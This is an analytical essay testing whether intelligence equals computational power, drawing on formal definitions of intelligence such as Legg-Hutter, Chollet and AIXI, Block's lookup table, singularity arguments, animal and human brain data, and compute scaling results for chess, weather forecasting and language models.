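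Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. On each turn it sends the agent an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
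- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

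The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Also, no program can calculate K for every environment, so Υ is a definition and not a usable test. The complexities also depend somewhat on the programming language used for the descriptions.

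Those problems all concern the weights, and solving them would still leave the formula without a term for the number of operations the agent performs. The symbol π represents only how the agent's next action depends on what has happened so far. A program that takes a century over each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second.

Legg and Hutter's agent and environment take turns, so the environment stays the same until the agent acts. Real environments often change while a machine is still computing. If a self-driving car took a minute to recognise a pedestrian, it would brake too late, and in the formula's terms it would be following a worse rule. Speed can therefore raise a machine's score, but only by improving what the machine manages to do.

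Ranking by computational power would put two of Legg and Hutter's examples in the wrong order. One is Deep Blue, the chess computer that Moravec rated at about 3 million MIPS. It can only play chess, so its Υ is very low. The other is a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It repeats that action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. A cheap computer could run this program, yet it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn at least a little in many environments.

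### Dividing by the resources used

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the risks of advanced AI, thought that a definition of intelligence should give credit for finding an easier way to do something, which a measure that ignores computation doesn't do. In 2012 they defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, where optimisation power is the ability to steer the world towards the outcomes one prefers. By this definition, if two programs do everything equally well and one needs a hundred times as much computation, the other is a hundred times as intelligent.

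On this definition, equating intelligence with computational power gets the relationship backwards, because doing the same with less computation is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote a similar definition from Kurzweil, who had once described intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in achieving goals. That is hard to reconcile with measuring humanity's intelligence by its calculations per second.

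Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence to be "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition needn't mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to say the resulting machines weren't intelligent just because they used so much computing power. Their best example is a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. We would not call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

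This rat is also a useful test of the identity claim. If its smaller brain performs fewer operations than the person's, the rat is more intelligent by Muehlhauser and Salamon's ratio, equally intelligent by Legg and Hutter's approach, and less intelligent by the identity claim. The last result is the hardest to defend, because the rat can learn and reason as well as the person can.

A program that does half as well as another with a tenth of the computation scores five times higher on the ratio of performance to resources, though few people would call it more intelligent. It is also unclear what counts as a resource. A rich person can buy a house that a poor person can't without being any cleverer, so anyone using the ratio has to decide whether to count money as a resource along with brainpower.

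The AI researcher François Chollet also treated intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but he divided by information instead of computation. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that developers can buy skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building the solution into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. For each task, his measure is roughly:

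skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the system has to go beyond what worked in training. Suppose a program is given two examples, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A short rule that positive numbers are true fits both, but it fails if the next case is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet averages the results over possible courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks people value.

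Computation does not appear in this formula either. A learner that runs ten times faster but learns the same things from the same examples gets the same score, while one that needs fewer examples because it thinks about each for a week gets a higher score. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions for situations where they matter. Heavy use of computation would lower a learner's score only if the formula included such an addition.

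Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one, and others have questioned how much it covers. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles that applies his definition, may measure a talent for that type of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

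### When more computation does help

People who equate intelligence with computational power can reply that speed matters more than these arguments imply. Hutter points out that many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which produce better results the more computation they get. A chess program that looks further ahead chooses better moves. The size of the improvement has to be measured, but it would raise the program's score on Legg and Hutter's formula.

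Legg and Hutter describe a simple example based on a playground slide. At the bottom, an agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and collects a reward about sixteen times as large as the one for resting. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, while one that adds up the next two does a little more computing and finds that climbing yields more reward.

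AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, is the extreme case. On every turn it considers all the environments that might explain what it has seen so far, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It works through every possible future in each environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can have a higher Υ, but AIXI needs infinite computation to achieve this. With just two possible actions and two possible observations on each turn, the next fifty turns can go about 10³⁰ different ways. Checking each of these with a single operation, for just one environment, would take about a thousand times as much computation as training GPT-6 Astra did. AIXI has infinitely many environments to consider, and it also needs the values of K, which no program can calculate.

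AIXI is as close as theory comes to supporting the claim that intelligence is the same as computational power, because unlimited computation gives it the greatest possible intelligence. This result holds only for AIXI. According to Hutter, some search and planning programs also reach the best possible answer with unlimited computation, but on more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, programs stop improving before they reach it. A computer that only adds random numbers does not become more intelligent, however long it runs.

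Intelligence also has an upper limit on this measure, while computation has none. Hutter gives the example of a world that contains only noughts and crosses. Once a player has a perfect strategy, extra speed can't improve its play. Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to search every line to the end of the game, but the search would take any real computer far too long, so there is always room to improve. Changing the scale so that perfect play scored infinity wouldn't make anyone play better. Hutter doubts that people are close to the limit in the real world, though he can't rule it out.

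Hutter concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". That is fair, since for the right program, too little time can lead to the same bad move as too little intelligence. But speed and intelligence are still different things because, as Hutter also observes, people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does well on the Turing test while hardly computing. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and decides whether the partner is a person or a machine. Block's machine contains an enormous table of possible conversations, with a sensible next remark beside each one. It looks up the conversation so far and prints the remark beside it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains that enough memory can reduce computing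 to a minimum.

Block used the example to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone, since the table passes but seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter would still call an agent intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments, whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

Computation seems to be what Block's machine lacks, but this could support the identity claim only if we leave out the computation used to work out the machine's remarks in advance. If we count only the lookup, the machine has almost no intelligence, which fits most people's intuition. If we also count filling the table, the machine is vastly more intelligent than the person whose conversation it reproduces, even though it never says anything that person wouldn't. A defender of the claim needs a reason to exclude the earlier computation, and the number of operations doesn't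 provide one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a better account of what is strange about the table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for a whole conversation, so the table is finite and some computer program could in principle pass the test. But the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson cites an upper limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any observable process. At eight bits a character, a table with an entry for every possible string of 51 characters would exceed that limit.

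Any machine that people could build would have to be far more compact. Aaronson reports an argument that a compact program could pass the Turing test only if it contained much of what we expect in a mind, such as abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Critics of the philosopher John Searle had used this argument against his claim that a program could pass without understanding anything. Aaronson finds it extremely interesting but does not adopt it as a test of whether something has a mind.

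If the argument is right, a mind differs from the table because it needs far less memory. A compact program has to work out its replies, which takes some computation, and probably a lot. But on this argument, it counts as intelligent because it does with a short program what would otherwise take an impossible amount of memory. That is closer to Muehlhauser and Salamon's view than to the identity claim.

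Aaronson also considered the possibility that any program able to pass the test must grow exponentially with the test's length, but he saw no compelling evidence for this. Today's language models are strong evidence against it, because they hold long conversations and fit on a modest number of chips.

### Doubling every two subjective years

The identity claim can turn a forecast of faster computers into a forecast of unlimited intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward a short argument in 1996, which Hutter quotes as the most compelling case for a technological singularity. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers spend those two years working on it. Once machines as capable as human researchers do the work, what matters is two years of *their* time. They take two years over the first doubling. Their computers are now twice as fast, so they do the next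 two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. The tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and the twentieth about two minutes before. At four years, speed is infinite. Under ordinary doubling every two years, it would only have quadrupled.

The sum is correct, but it depends on each doubling taking the same amount of work. If each one takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the series adds up to eight years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years.

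The argument also leaves out the speed of the researchers' surroundings. Hutter considers this case, a fast agent in a slow world. Suppose building each new generation of chips takes a month, however fast the designers think. Every doubling then takes at least a month, so the series has no finite sum. At one doubling a month, computing speed would still increase more than 4,000-fold each year, but to researchers running at a thousand times human speed, each month would feel like 83 years of waiting. Hutter adds that physics will probably prevent infinite speed, although present computers are so far from the physical limits that speed could grow enormously before reaching them.

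The series adds up the time between doublings of speed, so even if every assumption holds, it shows only that the machines' speed grows without limit. The machines begin as the equals of human researchers, and nothing about them changes except how fast they run, which makes them what Vinge calls weakly superhuman. If their simulated surroundings speed up with them, they won't notice any difference. To conclude that their intelligence also grows without limit, one has to add the premise that intelligence is the same as computational power.

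Even if speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent, researchers with a thousand years to spare might use them to design better minds. Bostrom argued that speed and quality superintelligence are initially good at different things, but that each could eventually produce the other. How quickly this happens depends on how much improvement a given amount of thinking yields. Hanson had asked Moravec for an equation describing much the same relationship, and Yudkowsky later made it the central issue himself. *New report*, which introduces Yudkowsky's paper on the subject, lists larger brains, faster brains and better mind designs as separate results of investing in more thought. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the feedback comes from better software alone, and could plausibly keep accelerating progress even if the hardware never improved.

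## Do brains with more processing power show more intelligence?

When the early forecasters chose their thresholds, the only intelligent things they could study were animals, including people. If computational power is a good measure of intelligence, animals with more powerful brains should be more intelligent, and the same should hold among people.

### The argument from animals

Moravec began his 1976 essay with examples of intelligence in distantly related animals. He pointed out that octopuses and humans both descend from something like a hydra, a tiny water animal with a simple net of nerves. Birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago and use different parts of the forebrain for similar kinds of learning. Yet he described an octopus that pulled the cork from a bowl to reach a lobster, crows that could recognise up to seven objects without counting (people manage three or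 four), and elephants that, before stealing bananas at night, stuffed mud into the bells they wore. He reasoned that if evolution had produced intelligence several times by trial and error, engineers should be able to produce it too.

He also thought that intelligence required a large nervous system. By his figures, a hundred neurons are enough for most animals that stay in one place, a thousand for a slug, a million for a bee and a billion for an animal whose eyes form images. He claimed that every animal close to human intelligence has about a hundred billion. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson and other commentators, he asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence, given that its brain is only about a thousand times smaller than ours. He estimated that AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain, which would make them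 100,000 times less powerful than a mouse's brain.

McCarthy objected in 1976 that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He was criticising what he took to be an argument for building neural nets because animals have them, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood it. His objection applies equally to brain size. Evolution modifies existing animals, so it misses designs that an engineer would find easily, such as wheels. If every intelligent animal has a large brain, that shows how much nerve tissue evolution needed, but an engineer might need much less. Moravec half conceded this when he presumed that physics allowed for something equivalent to a human being but "vastly smaller and more efficient".

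### Which animal has the most powerful brain?

Moravec had few good neuron counts. Researchers can now get them quickly by grinding brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counting the nuclei in small samples, and using a stain to identify those from neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) used this method on an African elephant in *The elephant brain in numbers*. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used it on a whale in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used an older method on ten pilot whales, counting neurons in thin slices under a microscope and scaling up.

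| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant (one animal) | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Pilot whale (average of ten) | 3,608 g | no figure | 37.2 billion (disputed) |
| Minke whale (one animal) | 2,684 g | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Raven | about 15 g | about 2 billion (rough estimate) | no layered cortex |

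People rank fourth by brain mass and second by total neurons, with a third as many neurons as the elephant. In the cortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain, people have about three times as many neurons as the elephant but fewer than half as many as the pilot whale, if the whale count is right.

Elephants are a serious problem for the view that intelligence is the same as computational power. An elephant's brain has about three times the mass of a human brain and three times the neurons, so on that view elephants should be far more intelligent than we are. Moravec might have accepted something like this, since he thought humans were probably not the most intelligent animals individually and owed their dominance to culture. McCarthy thought individual humans probably were the most intelligent animals.

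An elephant has 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that some of these neurons serve the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle. Anyone who dismisses these neurons because they do the wrong kind of work must accept that intelligence depends on what a brain computes as well as how much.

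Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that people are cleverer than elephants because they have more neurons in the cortex. They had earlier proposed that the best guide to intelligence was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, but elephants have 256 billion by that count and humans about 85 billion, which ruled that measure out. The narrower version may be correct, since much reasoning depends on the cortex. But if researchers choose a measure because it ranks people first, that ranking is no longer evidence for the measure.

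The pilot whale count was also evidence against the narrower version. Mortensen and colleagues argued that if a whale has more cortical neurons than a person, the number of these neurons can't explain human abilities. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues replied that such counts are far too high. An earlier microscope study had counted at most 215 neurons in each minke whale brain and estimated a total of 12.8 billion in the cortex, four times Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' figure. They estimate that the study's viewing frames were so small that they contained less than one neuron on average. Their group had previously predicted about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale, a twelfth of the published number.

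The criticism of the sampling is convincing, and other laboratories have found that the newer method agrees with careful microscope counts. Still, the new figure comes from a single minke whale, and Herculano-Houzel, who champions the cortical measure, co-wrote the paper. Even neuron counts for the same species can differ by a factor of four between methods, and estimating processing power would also require estimating what each neuron computes.

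### Ravens and apes

The performance of crows and their relatives is even harder to explain by brain size. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave birds a test of self-control that other researchers had used on 36 species. A bird first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the bird must go to the open end again instead of pecking at the food through the wall. Five ravens did this correctly in all ten of their trials. Chimpanzees, whose brains are 25 times as large as ravens', also scored 100%. Jackdaws scored 97% and gorillas 94%, although a gorilla's brain is 94 times the size of a jackdaw's.

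Part of the explanation is that birds have small, tightly packed neurons. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. A human brain has about 57 million neurons per gram, and doubling that density gives an estimate of 1.7 billion neurons for a raven. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because small primate brains are denser than ours. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* adds that some crows and parrots have as many neurons as some primates in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Neuron counts therefore make the raven's performance less surprising, but don't fully explain it. A gorilla has about 8 billion neurons in its cortex alone, several times as many as a raven has in its whole brain, but did slightly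 worse on the test.

The tube test can't show that ravens are as intelligent as chimpanzees. Both got full marks, so a harder test might separate them, and self-control is only one part of intelligence. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that parrots averaged 45% on the same test, against 96% for Kabadayi's ravens, crows and jackdaws. The two groups have similar brain sizes and neuron densities and often do equally well on demanding tasks. Either birds with similar brains can differ greatly in self-control, or the test partly measures something else, such as experience with transparent surfaces, which all of Kabadayi's birds had.

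There is also substantial evidence that brain size matters. In the original study of 36 species, absolute brain size predicted performance better than anything else the researchers tried, though only seven of the species were birds. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites a similar result for a score that combines several kinds of test. Kabadayi and colleagues found that birds with larger brains did better than other birds. As Chappell puts it, brain size predicts performance within a group of related animals but can't explain the differences between groups. Sandberg had made much the same point about comparing machines by MIPS.

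Even within a group of animals, large brains may have more to do with large bodies than with intelligence. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculate that body size explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neurons among mammals and about 90% among primates. People have roughly the number expected for a primate of their weight. If bigger bodies need more neurons to run them, some of the extra processing power is not available for thinking. Caspar and colleagues call neuron counts "noisy" predictors of animal cognition and regard them as one factor among many.

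### Brain size and test scores in people

Comparing people avoids many of these problems, because they have the same basic brain design and can take the same tests. Researchers report the strength of the relationship between brain size and test scores as a correlation, r, which is 0 if there is no straight-line relationship and 1 if the plotted points fall exactly on a rising line. Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in scores that brain size accounts for statistically.

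*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 194 samples. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used a single large British health study, and also cites an earlier analysis of the same study that relied on one short reasoning test.

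| Data | People | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 samples combined | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| UK Biobank, four tests | 18,426 with a scan and at least one test | 0.276 | 7.6% |
| UK Biobank, one test | 13,608 | 0.19 | 3.6% |

A brain-scan study published in 1991 found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence in twenty healthy men, which would explain about a quarter of the variation in intelligence. Later and larger studies mostly found weaker correlations. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable ways of choosing and analysing the data, and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. These would explain 1% to 14% of the variation, so the relationship is real but modest whichever method is used.

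In the UK Biobank sample, brain volume averaged 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 111. On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a correlation of 0.276 means people with brains about 10% larger than average tend to score about 4 points higher. Brain volume is still a poor guide to any one person's score.

Brain size also fails to predict how men and women compare in intelligence. Cox and colleagues note that men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. At 4 points per standard deviation, men should score about 6 points higher, but studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain, including its connections, compensate for the difference in size. In a study of 672 older people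 that Cox and colleagues cite, brain size alone explained about 12% of the variation in intelligence, and adding measures of the brain's tissue and wiring raised this to 21%.

None of these correlations proves that a larger brain makes someone more intelligent, since good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both. Breeding experiments test the causal claim more directly, but the animal evidence is mixed. Caspar and colleagues cite research that found a benefit from extra neurons in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but not in laboratory mice.

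Learning and culture also affect what a brain can do. Nobody could do long division 10,000 years ago, and people didn't acquire the skill by growing larger brains. A child who learns it can solve problems that an untaught adult with a brain of the same size can't.

### Mental speed and test scores

Computational power is a speed, so quick thinking might seem closer to it than brain size. One of the four UK Biobank tests measures processing speed. About 15,600 people were shown a key that pairs shapes with numbers and had 60 seconds to fill in the right number under as many shapes as they could. Cox and colleagues found that people who did well on one of the four tests tended to do well on the others, and that a single general factor accounted for a third of the variation in scores. If all four tests reflected that factor equally, the speed test would correlate at about 0.33 with each of the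 others and explain about 11% of the variance in each.

This is a rough figure, but it suggests that mental speed is at least as closely related to test scores as brain size is. Some of the relationship between speed and scores comes from how the tests are timed and scored. People had two minutes for the verbal and numerical questions and three for the visual puzzles, and their score on the remaining test was the time they took to finish. Someone who thinks no better than average but works faster will answer more questions before time runs out.

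A high score on the shape test also does not show that someone's brain performs more operations per second. One person may memorise the key after a few rows while another keeps looking back at it. The first finishes sooner by using a better method, like the schoolchild who uses multiplication to add up the numbers from 1 to 100.

### From a tenth to a thousandfold

Human brains don't vary much in size. In the UK Biobank sample, a brain two standard deviations above the average is only about one and a half times as large as one two standard deviations below it. So a figure of 6% or 7% doesn't show that brain size hardly matters, because an effect that is weak over that range could still be huge over a factor of a thousand.

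We can't tell from human data how much a large difference in brain size would affect intelligence. If each 111 cubic centimetres corresponds to about 4 IQ points, a person with a mouse-sized brain, or no brain at all, would have an IQ of about 56. If instead each 10% change in size corresponds to 4 points, the mouse-sized brain would give an IQ of about −200. Both assumptions fit the narrow range of human brain sizes about equally well, but they give absurd answers outside it.

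Comparing mice with people covers the thousandfold gap, but many other things change along with size. According to Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, a mouse's cortex can hold nearly six times as many neurons per milligram as ours. The two species also differ in wiring, body, lifespan and what they can learn from others. Moravec was probably right that no amount of training would give a mouse human intelligence, and no known animal with a tiny brain comes close to the full range of human abilities. That is good evidence that evolved brains need to be fairly large to support those abilities, but the elephant shows that size isn't enough. Isolating the effect of size would require enlarging one brain a thousandfold without changing its design, which has never happened in nature.

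## How much better is a task done with more computation?

Engineers can give a program ten times as much computing power, change nothing else, and measure how much better it does, which can't be done with a brain. In the tasks that researchers have measured, each tenfold increase usually brings a modest and fairly steady gain, rather than the tenfold improvement we would see if performance rose in proportion to computation.

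### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines how performance changes with computing power in five fields. The chess data run from a 1957 program to a 2019 champion, and the Go data start in 1990. The weather data are temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency. The protein data come from a contest in which programs predict the shape a protein folds into, and the oil data come from BP's exploratory offshore wells. The paper fits a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power in each field, so the slope is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

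| Task | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variance explained | Gain when comparing changes (variance explained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% | 93 points (3%) |
| Go, Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% | 209 points (24%) |
| Weather, error 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each range | about ⅓ °F | 73–94% | 0.21 °F at 3 days (37%), unclear beyond |
| Protein folding, score out of 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points (95%) |
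| Oil, wells that succeed | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points (18%) |

Elo ratings rank players by their results. A lead of 242 points gives an expected score of about 80%, counting a draw as half a win. A program needs a hundred times its original computing power to gain a second 242 points and a thousand times to gain a third, so steady gains in rating require exponentially growing computation.

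In some tasks, each further improvement takes several times as much computation as the last. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions by ten. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and making the blocks half as wide takes about eight times the computation. The leading European model went from blocks 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by that rule takes nearly 13,000 times as much computation.

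How large the gain looks also depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, since every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ten times the computing power multiplies those odds by about four, which sounds much better than a gain of a few hundred points but is still less than proportional.

The high figures for variance explained call for some caution, because any two things that rise steadily for decades will correlate. Chess programs also gained better algorithms over the same years, and the fitted line includes some of that progress in the effect of hardware. The last column of the table gives a stricter test of whether bigger jumps in computing power went with bigger jumps in performance. In chess, the link nearly disappears. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is harsh, since programmers may need time to exploit a new machine. They base their causal claim on engineers'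 own experiments instead. Deep Blue's designers, for instance, expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, which is close to 242.

One experiment in the paper's appendix suggests a much smaller effect for proteins. The Rosetta@home project gave its protein-folding program more and more computing power. According to the regression, each tenfold increase added only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, although the gain is given as 3% to 8% in the accompanying text. The 6.7 points in the table come from comparing different programs, and the best ones had better methods as well as more computation.

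The oil result is the least convincing. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold in two decades. If every tenfold increase added 43 percentage points to its success rate, the rate should have risen by nearly 230 points, which is impossible. The estimate works only because Thompson and colleagues also assume that drilling became harder by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. They had hoped to study four companies but had usable data for only one.

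Weather forecasting has better data, which show how much a prediction of future progress can depend on the curve fitted to past results. NOAA's average temperature error three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by a third of a degree, halving the remaining error would take about 30,000 times the computing power. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by about 8%. On that curve, the same improvement would take 300 million times the computing power. The first curve explains 94% of the past variation and the second 92%, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either. If computing power grows by 50% a year, halving the error would take about 26 years on the first curve and 48 on the second.

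### Scaling laws for language models

Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train hundreds of them by the same method and vary only their size and the amount of data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be zero if the model always gave that token a probability of 1.

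A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as computation, data or model size grows. The usual form is a power law above a floor:

loss = E + k × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, k and a are constants found by fitting, and E is the irreducible error. Text has an irreducible error because nobody can be sure what follows "My sister's name is", however much they have read. If we subtract E from the loss and plot the remainder, the reducible loss, against C on logarithmic axes, we get a straight line.

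In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law relating loss to computation, with an exponent of 0.050 and no minimum loss above zero. Under this law, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.050), or 2²⁰, times the computation, which is about a million times as much. They recognised that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but their data showed no sign of this yet.

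Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and included a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Halving both fractions halves the reducible loss. Halving the fraction with N takes a model 2^(1 ÷ 0.34), or 7.7, times as large, and halving the fraction with D takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.28), or 11.9, times as much data. Together these take about 90 times the computation.

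That figure changed when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too heavily and that its fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the computation.

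Kaplan and colleagues' figure of a million is for halving the whole loss, while the later figures, including 49, are for halving only the part above the floor, so the drop does not mean that extra computation became more effective. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test its results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Using 49 times as much computation would lower the loss to 1.90 and raise the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 15.0%.

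Such small changes can still matter a great deal. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times the data. Under the corrected formula, their losses differ by only about 1%, yet Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on a broad test of academic subjects. The same amount of computation can therefore produce noticeably different models, depending on how a developer divides it between size and data.

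### Do the laws still hold?

The exponents from 2020 and 2022 are now dated. Recent research supports the pattern of smooth, diminishing returns much better than it supports any particular formula. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent, but warns that the exponents may not be universal and that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of the fitting. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says that the conditions under which scaling laws break down are still an open question.

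The Hoffmann formula is less reliable when extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test of the formula on the original data. It described all the models well when fitted to all of them. When the researchers fitted it only to the smaller training runs, it predicted the larger ones poorly across a 50-fold gap in computation, and the errors grew with the gap. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, computation increases 50-fold in about two and a half years, so a forecast for 2035 would have to extrapolate much further.

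In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This supports the conclusion in the title of Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The figures don't test a scaling law, though, because they show loss against date, not computation.

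A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an undramatic explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had not managed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then caught up while applying two years of research at once. If so, a scaling law may have held throughout, and the sudden improvement came from a sudden increase in computation together with better methods. (Methods can matter a lot: in small-scale tests, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that improvements in data alone between 2019 and 2025 were worth 12 times the computation.)

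Loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who helped lead the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

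### Hard problems and unpredictable ones

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that large gains in hardware bring only small gains on difficult problems. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with every item added, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. Naam's main example was computational chemistry, which remains hard although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and crudest methods in that field need four times the work for a problem twice the size.

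Naam applied the same reasoning to AI that designs better AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as those makers. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so progress would stop.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies to Naam that the 70% figure makes no sense, since an AI could copy itself and get 100%. More generally, proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is one such hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by painting lines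 on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

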